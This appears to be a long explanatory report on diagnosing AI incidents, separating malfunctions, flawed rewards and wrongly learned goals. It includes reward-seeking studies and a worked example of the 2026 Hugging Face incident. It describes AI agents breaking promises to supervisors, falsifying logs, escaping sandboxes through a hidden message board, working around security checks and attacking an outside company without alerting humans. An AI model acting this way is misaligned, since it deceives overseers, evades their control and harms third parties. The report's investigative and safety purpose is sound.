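The third question is hardest to answer when two goals have always led to the same behaviour. For example, many language models are trained with a grader, an automated process that scores their output. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model with the goal of helping users will write the same code as a reward-seeker, a model with the goal of satisfying the grader.

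Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous tendencies, found a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs about what the grader and other authorities prefer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might like single quotation marks and users double ones.
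2. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of articles, memos and other documents, about 4,600 for each authority.
3. Train one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses the style in question.

Suppose *R*₁ is the rate at which a model uses single quotation marks when the grader likes them, and *R*₂ is the rate when users like them. The difference *R*₁ − *R*₂ is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users'. The researchers mostly compare the log-odds of the two rates, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

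The documents have to cover both authorities and give them opposite preferences. In a preliminary version, the documents covered only one authority, and the models guessed that the others agreed with it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers also avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can recognise such a statement as a test and choose whatever they expect the tester to approve of. An investigator who asks a model after an accident what it was trying to do faces the same problem.

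To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, because it started out preferring the grader and learned its new role least well. That is plausible, but a small preference for one authority in a real investigation would still be weak evidence.

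They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training, so these were not the versions that customers used. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of authorities and every style. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. That counts against the idea that the later models had just become more suggestible. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

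In one experiment on dishonesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. It already behaved as though finishing the task was what mattered, and learning that the grader cared about honesty changed that. The comparison is imperfect because all of the documents discussed honesty, which probably made it more prominent in the model's answers. The same pattern appeared in a second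 task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report for regulators.

The method gives good answers to two of the three questions. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time under one set of beliefs, so it was capable of keeping it. Its behaviour also changed with what it believed the grader preferred, which is stronger evidence of a goal than an explanation fitted to past behaviour. But the experiment does not show whether o3's graders had ever rewarded broken promises. If they had, the dishonesty came at least partly from a specification gap. If every reward had been correct, it was goal misgeneralization. Reward-seeking can result from either, so an investigator who finds it still has to answer the first question, whether the rewards were correct.

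A developer could run this test after a real incident if it had kept the model and could recreate the situation. It would have to train at least two copies of the model on about 20 million tokens (short pieces of text) each and run the task hundreds of times. The result would apply only to the kind of task tested, because a model may seek reward when it writes code but not in conversation. It would also describe the model's tendency, which is not quite the same as the cause of a single act.

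Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after the relevant stage of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

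Ordinary records can supply evidence with less effort. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader, such as opening the grading script, in 39–42%. An investigator who read only the written reasoning would probably miss cases. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

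### When a rewarded cheat spreads

Sometimes the answer to the first question differs between parts of the behaviour. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model then misbehaved in situations that had little to do with those tasks, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

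The cheating is a specification gap because the reward reinforced it, but no reward had reinforced sabotage. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the bad behavior spread because such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target in its own right, separate from doing the task. Neither label alone covers the case, since the flawed reward produced the cheating directly and generalization produced the other bad habits.

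Højmark and colleagues measured a milder kind of spread in two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The training also made both models respond more strongly to a grader's supposed preference in a harmless choice between two ways of building a list in Python. The average shift towards that preference rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

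A partial remedy called inoculation prompting helps to separate a specification gap from a wrongly learned goal. During training, the developers add an instruction that permits the cheat. The cheat earns the same reward as before, but less misbehaviour spreads to other situations. The reward alone therefore can't determine how far the misbehaviour spreads. What the model learns also depends on whether it was disobeying anyone when it earned the reward. However, the instruction also changes the specification, by bringing what the developers ask for closer to what they reward. After an incident, a developer could retrain the model with the added instruction and check whether the harmful behaviour recurs, although this would be expensive at the scale of a commercial model.

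### Tracing a habit through training

Investigators would have better evidence if they could see when a habit took hold and what in the training encouraged it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, adapt an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. Let *s* be 1 if a response shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let *ω* be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how common the habit is, *ΔT*, is then the covariance of the two:

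*ΔT* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Suppose half of a model's responses show the habit, and a training step makes those responses 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. The average of *ωs* is 0.55 and the product of the two averages is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.05, and the habit's share rises from 50% to 55%. The equation doesn't include the reward function, so a habit can spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to appear in responses that are rewarded for some other reason.

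Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely matched how this habit grew.

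The training feedback here was correct and "pick the suggested answer" is a clear goal, but this may still not be goal misgeneralization. With four options, a model that can't do the arithmetic earns a reward a quarter of the time by guessing, and half the time by following hints that are right half the time. If the model learned to follow hints for this reason, it lacked the ability to pursue the intended goal, and under the second question this is a capability failure. Removing the hints would show whether the model can do the arithmetic. The model also saw many wrong hints in training and earned nothing for following them, so this is not good behaviour that broke down in new conditions.

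Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework with a similar purpose. Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can correct the cause instead of the symptom. This would give investigators a direct way to approach the first question. A trait that spread because it was itself rewarded points to a specification gap, while one that spread alongside correctly rewarded behaviour points to a wrongly learned goal.

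More varied training corrected the wrong goal in Monster Gridworld, but the framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, it also favours strategies that work in every environment, including seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model. This is compatible with the Monster Gridworld result. Variety removes a preference for shields because that preference fails once the monsters are gone, but trying to satisfy the grader is rewarded wherever there is a grader. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the intended goal, so training has no way to favour the intended goal. A company that diagnoses a wrongly learned goal and adds environments to correct it could therefore remove a narrow wrong goal and strengthen a broader one.

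Using either framework after an incident would require saved checkpoints from the period when the habit developed. In Soubki and colleagues' method, an investigator takes responses from one checkpoint and calculates how likely the next checkpoint is to produce them. Linking the change to a particular reward would also require the training tasks and their scores. A developer that had kept all this could do the analysis without rerunning the original training, but no one could do it with only the released model.

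## Recording mixed and uncertain causes

An investigation can find two causes, as with the model whose rewarded cheating led to sabotage. It can also fail to establish a cause with certainty because nobody kept the necessary records. The format chosen for recording the result limits what later readers can do with it.

### One label, several labels or a list of factors

The simplest format gives each incident one label. A regulator can then report that 30% of last year's incidents were malfunctions, and the shares add up to 100%, so trends are easy to follow. But the rater has to discard every cause except one, and the totals depend on the rule for choosing it. Suppose late camera images and a reward that ignored cyclists both contributed to each of 100 robot accidents. If engineers always check the camera first, a rater who records the first cause they find will report 100 malfunctions. A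 rater who records the cause that takes longest to fix might report 100 specification gaps.

Giving an incident several labels records each of its causes. Researchers can count the incidents with each label and search for combinations, although the counts will add up to more than the number of incidents. However, the labels do not show how the causes are related. For the cheating model, the labels "specification gap" and "goal misgeneralization" do not show that the reward produced the cheating and generalization produced the sabotage, which a developer would need to know to choose a fix.

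Labels can also make different cases look alike. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* repeats an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A taxonomy could classify both as collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions, so an engineer looking for earlier stop-sign errors would have to read every case.

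The third format is a list of causal factors, the conditions without which the incident would not have happened or would have been less likely. Each factor has its own evidence and confidence level. This format is best for choosing a fix, because each factor has its own remedy, and for finding similar cases, because readers can search for a particular condition. However, it takes much more work, and two investigators may divide the same event into different numbers of factors. Factors written as free text are also hard to count.

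The counting problem mostly disappears if the investigator gives each factor a label from a fixed set. A program can then reduce the list to several labels by dropping the detail, or to one label by applying a stated rule. Because nobody can recover the factors from a label, a factor list is the better record when there is enough evidence to fill it in. If the only source is a three-paragraph news story, most of the fields would be empty.

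Three confidence levels are probably enough. A factor is "confirmed" if a test or record from the incident establishes it, "probable" if evidence from the incident favours it over the alternatives, and "possible" if it fits the known facts but no evidence favours it. GMF's "known" and "potential" roughly match the first two.

Recording confidence levels lets a report give a range instead of a single count. If 12 incidents have a confirmed specification gap and another 20 have a probable or possible one, the true number is between 12 and 32, assuming the raters missed none. A chart of confirmed cases alone would rise whenever companies published more post-mortems, even if the systems had not changed.

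### Leveson's case against root causes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to searching for a single cause. In *Safety-III* (2026), she writes that "there is no such thing as a root cause". She attributes accidents to inadequate control over a system's parts and their interactions. The controls include software checks, staffing rules and regulation, and in her approach an investigation should find out why they did not prevent the loss.

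Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert. She thinks most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability. If she is right, an investigator who looks only for broken parts will usually miss important causes.

A plane crash in 2006 illustrates her method for analysing accidents, called CAST. Comair flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and the runway was too short. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* (2016) presents an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, who found no physical failure in the aircraft. The pilots believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26, and did not check their compass heading. A rater with room for one label would write "pilot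 error", but Nelson found problems well beyond the cockpit:

- The airport had changed the taxi route during construction, and the crew's chart did not match it.
- The airport faxed a local notice to Comair, which left it out of the crew's flight papers and trusted a recorded airport broadcast to pass such notices on.
- The controllers did not include all the local notices in that broadcast.
- One controller was handling both the tower and the radar, and cleared the plane for take-off while it waited at the wrong runway.
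- Federal officials wanted two controllers on duty, but had given this guidance only verbally.

For each organisation, Nelson recorded its safety responsibilities, what it did wrong, the mistaken belief behind that, and the circumstances. The airport, for example, believed that following federal guidelines was enough. Retraining the pilots would not have fixed any of these problems. The MIT lecture calls the comfort of naming one cause "root cause seduction". Naming one cause gives an organisation an illusion of control, but the same accident happens again.

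Choosing a root cause can also distort statistics. According to slides hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, pilots are almost always in the chain of events, so an investigator can always choose something they did. After a while, people take it as established that pilots cause most accidents. A trained model is in much the same position, because it produces the harmful output in most AI incidents and an investigator can always blame it.

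Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, similarly describes accidents as the result of several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". This is often true, but sometimes either of two causes is enough. Suppose the delivery robot has late images and a reward that ignores cyclists, and the company reruns the accident in four ways:

| Images | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Ignores cyclists | Robot pulls out |
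| Fresh | Ignores cyclists | Robot pulls out to save time |
| Late | Corrected, with retraining | Robot pulls out because the lane looks empty |
| Fresh | Corrected, with retraining | Robot waits |

When either of two causes would have produced the failure on its own, neither is necessary. An investigator who corrects one cause at a time will see no improvement and may wrongly rule out both. The European Commission's draft guidance treats an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, and applying that test to each cause separately would also rule out both. The investigator has to correct both together, and then record that either would have been sufficient.

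### Why regulators still need categories

The main reply to Leveson is that somebody has to see patterns across many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues write that population-level analysis requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. The European Commission also gives early warning of harmful patterns as the first purpose of its reporting rules. A regulator with a thousand analyses like Nelson's would learn a lot about each accident, but could not easily tell whether component faults were becoming more common.

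Statistical methods rely on a system's parts behaving regularly and randomly enough to average out. Leveson thinks this is seldom true of complex systems that combine people and technology. However, she wants systems theory to supplement statistical methods, and she credits extensive data collection with making aviation and nuclear power safer.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, used in aviation, lets analysts count the causes of an accident without choosing a root cause. It sorts causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. An analyst can record a budget cut, a missing supervisor, a tired pilot and a wrong turn for the same crash.

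Leveson's argument is a good reason not to give each incident a single label, but each factor can still have one. "Malfunction", "specification gap" and "goal misgeneralization" work better as labels for factors than for incidents. A record also needs room for factors that fit none of these labels, such as Uber's poor oversight of its operators before the Tempe crash.

### A framework for agent incidents

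*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, applies a similar approach to AI agents, tracing an incident through the three groups of factors mentioned earlier. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", the ordinary code that passes inputs to the model and connects it to tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.

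System and contextual factors together lead to cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscribers need repeat billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). These categories describe what went wrong more than why, because a flawed reward, a wrongly learned goal or a lack of ability could each lead an agent to build its own card form.

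The causes appear mostly among the system factors. The framework's detailed list has an entry for scaffolding that "does not function as intended", which is a malfunction, and one for feedback that specifies "an undesirable proxy goal", which is a specification gap. Another covers learning methods that do not robustly instil the intended "goal, capability/behavior, or knowledge". That entry would have to be split because it combines goal misgeneralization with capability failure.

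Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of record:

- **Activity logs:** the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version, a log of changes, and in serious cases access to the model so that investigators can rerun the incident.
- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, what it did with them, and any errors they returned.

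Incident reports would include information that is not sensitive, and developers would keep the rest for investigators. However, logs may be deleted before an incident comes to light. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using people's accounts. They also caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

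These records are more useful for finding faults and bad inputs than for identifying learned goals. The change log covers training data, feedback and learning methods, but the framework does not specifically call for saved checkpoints or the rewards given to particular training answers. Without them, an investigator can rarely tell a flawed reward from a wrongly learned goal.

### The evidence each label needs

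The table combines these records with the tests described earlier.

| Evidence | Malfunction | Specification gap | Goal misgeneralization | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component logs | To find the part that departed from its design | To rule out a fault | To rule out a fault | Developer or deployer |
| Written requirements | To establish how the part should work | To find what they omit | To establish the intended goal | Developer or deployer; users have their own prompts |
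| Reward and training data | Only if the training code is suspect | To check whether the bad behaviour scored well | To check that the feedback was correct | Developer |
| Reruns of the model | To see whether restoring the part prevents the harm | To see whether correcting the instruction or reward prevents it | To check that the system could do the right thing, and to test the proposed goal | Developer; outsiders if the weights are public |

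Developers hold nearly all the evidence about an incident's cause, so outsiders often cannot choose even between broad explanations. In 2025 security researchers found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues concluded from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Logs and reasoning records might show which explanation was right, but Microsoft had not published them.

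A rater with only news reports can sometimes identify a probable specification gap. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions to require a specific response on a political topic. That statement is enough to make a gap in the instructions probable.

Goal misgeneralization is much harder to establish from the news. A story may contain evidence that the system acted competently, and its behaviour may fit some unintended goal. But a story almost never describes the training feedback, and a flawed reward could have produced the same behaviour. If *G* is goal misgeneralization, *S* is a specification gap and *E* is the content of the story, then by Bayes' rule:

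*P*(*G*|*E*) / *P*(*S*|*E*) = [*P*(*E*|*G*) / *P*(*E*|*S*)] × [*P*(*G*) / *P*(*S*)]

When the story describes only behaviour that both causes would produce about equally often, the fraction in the first brackets is close to 1, so reading the story barely changes the odds. They still depend on how common each cause is in general, which nobody knows, so the rater should stop at "possible". Even that label needs some support, such as signs of competent behaviour towards a particular goal, or raters could attach it to almost any incident. A published account of the training feedback, or an experiment on a model with public weights, could justify more confidence.

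### What the EU requires

Regulators can demand evidence that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. The final text of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), lists nine kinds of information that companies must report after a serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the law, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

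One of the nine items is a root-cause analysis. It must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Despite its name, this is close to a list of factors. The code prescribes no method and does not explicitly require information about the reward or the training data. A company could describe a user's prompt and a filter that missed it without saying whether training had rewarded such answers.

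The analysis also comes late. The first report, due within two to 15 days depending on the harm, covers the chain of events but not the root cause. Companies then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a complete final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company has no fixed deadline for explaining the cause. It must note any missing information and keep its documentation for at least five years, which should help if someone later questions the diagnosis.

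High-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, come under a separate part of the law. The European Commission's draft form for them, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has tick-boxes for types of harm, but companies describe causes in their own words. A regulator could therefore count deaths automatically, but not causes.

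### Who gains from which label

A developer has reasons to call a design problem a bug. A bug sounds accidental, and the company can fix it and close the matter. A specification gap means that somebody chose the wrong objective, and perhaps that every model trained on the same reward needs attention. The company may be able to use the bug label without lying. When programmers leave cyclists out of the reward code, the label depends on which specification is used as the reference, and the company can choose the more convenient specification.

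Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* reports that industrial investigators sometimes leave causes they have identified out of the record, often because of organisational politics. Ezell and colleagues likewise think AI developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer knowingly passing off a design problem as a bug, and Anthropic blamed its own design choices for two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that mislabelled an incident would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

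Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a provider may be more tempted to blame the user. The Commission's definition of malfunction is broad enough to cover all three causes, so choosing between them would not spare the provider from reporting. But the Commission's draft guidance excludes incidents that result from wrong, unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, so a provider that attributes an accident to such an error might not have to report it. A business using the system has the opposite interest. Researchers who study goal misgeneralization may be too quick to find it.

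The Commission has tried to make honest reporting less risky. Its form for high-risk systems states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed. The law firm act legal writes that reporting an incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing either, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. It would also help to name who assigned each label and what evidence they had, so that someone with a different interest can check the label.

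### A record template

Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form in which reporters first describe the system's observable behaviour, without causal explanations. This is worth copying, because readers who reject the diagnosis can still use the description. Reporters can also tick several suspected factors, but "model issue" would cover both a flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal. They mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, but do not rate their confidence in each suspected factor.

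The template below adds the missing distinctions. The record should begin with the system's exact version and behaviour, the dates, and the rater's name, employer and sources. The rater then completes one column for each factor. The example covers the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, as an outsider could record it from OpenAI's public statements.

| Field | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
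| Condition that contributed to the harm | Reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Spread from mild flattery to endorsing users' anger |
| Label | Specification gap | Goal misgeneralization |
| Reference specification, date and owner | Reward used for the April 2025 update, OpenAI | Reward used for the April 2025 update, OpenAI |
| Evidence for | OpenAI's assessment that the ratings weakened a signal holding sycophancy in check | None specific to this incident |
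| Evidence against or missing | Other changes in the same update may have contributed | No public record of how the worst answers scored in training |
| Relation to other factors | May have produced the mild flattery | May have extended the effect of factor 1 |
| Confidence | Probable | Possible |
| Most useful next test | Retrain without the ratings | Score the worst answers with the April reward |

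## Worked example: the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident was more serious than the GPT-4o one, and outside investigators examined it, whereas the GPT-4o record relies on a company's public statements. Long reports from OpenAI and the investigators provide enough evidence to fill in most of a record, and different parts of the incident appear to have different causes.

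### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and was intended to work alone. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

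On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service, which agents also used to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board by the end of 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

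According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, so this was not misuse.

### The two reports

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine of its researchers, and analysed the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13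 July.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of them about how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in the agents' work and expect there were others. They also could not rule out that the model had misled them.

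About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or different logs, but a rater should check any important log entry against a second source. Wijk and colleagues did this for a sample of messages by tracing them to the agents that wrote them.

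### Faults in the test environment

The shared service had security flaws, unknown to OpenAI, that let agents reach the internet from sandboxes that should have prevented it. These flaws are malfunctions because the software departed from its design by granting access that its own rules forbade. OpenAI reproduced the flaws with the service's developer, so this factor is "confirmed".

OpenAI had also accidentally run something close to a restoration test. In late June, agents had taken control of the same service through a different flaw. OpenAI blocked that route, rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and had found another way to the internet. Repairing one fault did not prevent the behaviour, because the agents looked for another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that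 researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

The message board, by contrast, resulted from a specification gap in the design of the test environment, which is also confirmed. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated from one another but gave them a shared service that did not isolate them. Wijk and colleagues understand that the service's developer did not design it to keep users from communicating. Agents could post with the minimal permissions they needed for ordinary work, so the service did not have to malfunction for them to communicate. A rater who used OpenAI's isolation requirement as the reference could reasonably call this gap a malfunction of the sandbox as a whole.

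### Tasks that could not be solved as set

Many ExploitGym tasks may have no intended solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the vulnerability the task specifies. OpenAI reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no model had ever produced a correct answer.

These percentages measure different things. A task may be unsolved only because it is very hard. An agent may also get the flag from an "impossible" task by some other route, and OpenAI's scoring would count that as correct. Such flags could explain why the estimate of impossible tasks is higher than the share of unsolved ones.

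Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones. The other 700 tasks supplied the remaining 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that hard or impossible tasks contributed, but it does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time spent on the task. Agents probably work longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

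"Specification gap" is a better label for the impossible tasks than "malfunction", with a confidence of "probable". The instructions asked for something that nobody had shown to be possible, and the scoring gave agents no credit for reporting that they were stuck. Wijk and colleagues call the tasks effectively "broken", which suggests a malfunction, but there is no working version to restore. OpenAI's planned remedy fits the specification gap label because it expands the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

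### What the scoring rewarded

OpenAI's scorer for ExploitGym checked only whether the flag was correct. It would have given full marks to an agent that cheated, even though the instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified vulnerability. That is a clear specification gap, but it probably did not cause the attack, because the agents did not know about it.

Some agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in many cases agents kept trying to break into Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because they thought the flag alone would not pass. Submitting the flag would have been enough. A rater who found the lax scorer and looked no further would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real flaw.

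The rewards used in training are a more plausible cause. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that some had rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a software library gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another was rewarded for taking control of parts of its test machine to meet a requirement that its tools could not satisfy. Both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training that contributed to the research model.

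The research model had also trained during the weeks when an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. In early August, before OpenAI published these findings, Willison (2026) suspected that reward-based training of a new model was key to what went wrong.

Some of the training feedback was therefore incorrect, which makes this a specification gap under the first decision question. OpenAI has confirmed that it rewarded cheating in training but says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, so the factor is "probable".

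### Crossing known limits

The agents understood their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

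These findings contradict an early report from late July, in which Fortune (2026) said the models may not even have considered the work cheating. The difference affects the choice of remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive actions for approval should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will work around the filter. The Hugging Face agents were mostly trying to pass their test, and their reasoning contains little about evading human detection, but they worked around automated security checks that blocked them.

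A capability failure is unlikely. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. That result may not apply to the research model, which OpenAI stopped running on 25 July, but it suggests that models of this kind can stay within their limits and that better instructions might have prevented much of the harm.

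The agents' behaviour fits the goal of getting a passing score by any available route. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully.

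Seeking a pass by any route could still come from a specification gap. The agent that copied the software library questioned whether this was allowed, then went ahead and was rewarded. Training may therefore have rewarded agents for overriding their doubts as well as for cheating. It is less clear whether training rewarded attacks on an outside company. During training runs in May, agents used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. If those runs were rewarded, that would be evidence for a specification gap, whereas a pattern of correct feedback would be evidence for goal misgeneralization.

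Rewards explain less well why the agents helped one another. Some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to run an experiment for the others, although the score for their own task gave them no reason to. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalization from that training. If so, this would be goal misgeneralization, because the models learned from correct feedback to help other agents and kept doing so where OpenAI wanted them to work alone.

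Goal misgeneralization is only "possible" for both the attack on an outsider and the help between agents, for two reasons. Many of the agents that volunteered had concluded that they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also found rare cases in which training had reinforced collaboration between agents through improvised channels.

### The completed record

The table condenses the record template to one row per factor.

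| Factor | Label | Reference specification | Confidence | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown security flaws in the shared service | Malfunction | The service's access rules, July 2026, its developer | Confirmed | Rerun with the flaws repaired |
| Shared service that let agents communicate | Specification gap | The service's design, July 2026, its developer | Confirmed | Rerun with a separate service for each agent |
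| Tasks with no known solution and no credit for stopping | Specification gap | ExploitGym instructions and scoring, July 2026, the benchmark's authors and OpenAI | Probable | Rerun with credit for reporting a broken task |
| Training that rewarded cheating and probing | Specification gap | Rewards for the research model, from May 2026, OpenAI | Probable | Retrain without the rewarded cheats |
| Willingness to attack an outside company for a pass | Goal misgeneralization | Rewards for the research model, from May 2026, OpenAI | Possible | Check how similar behaviour scored in training |
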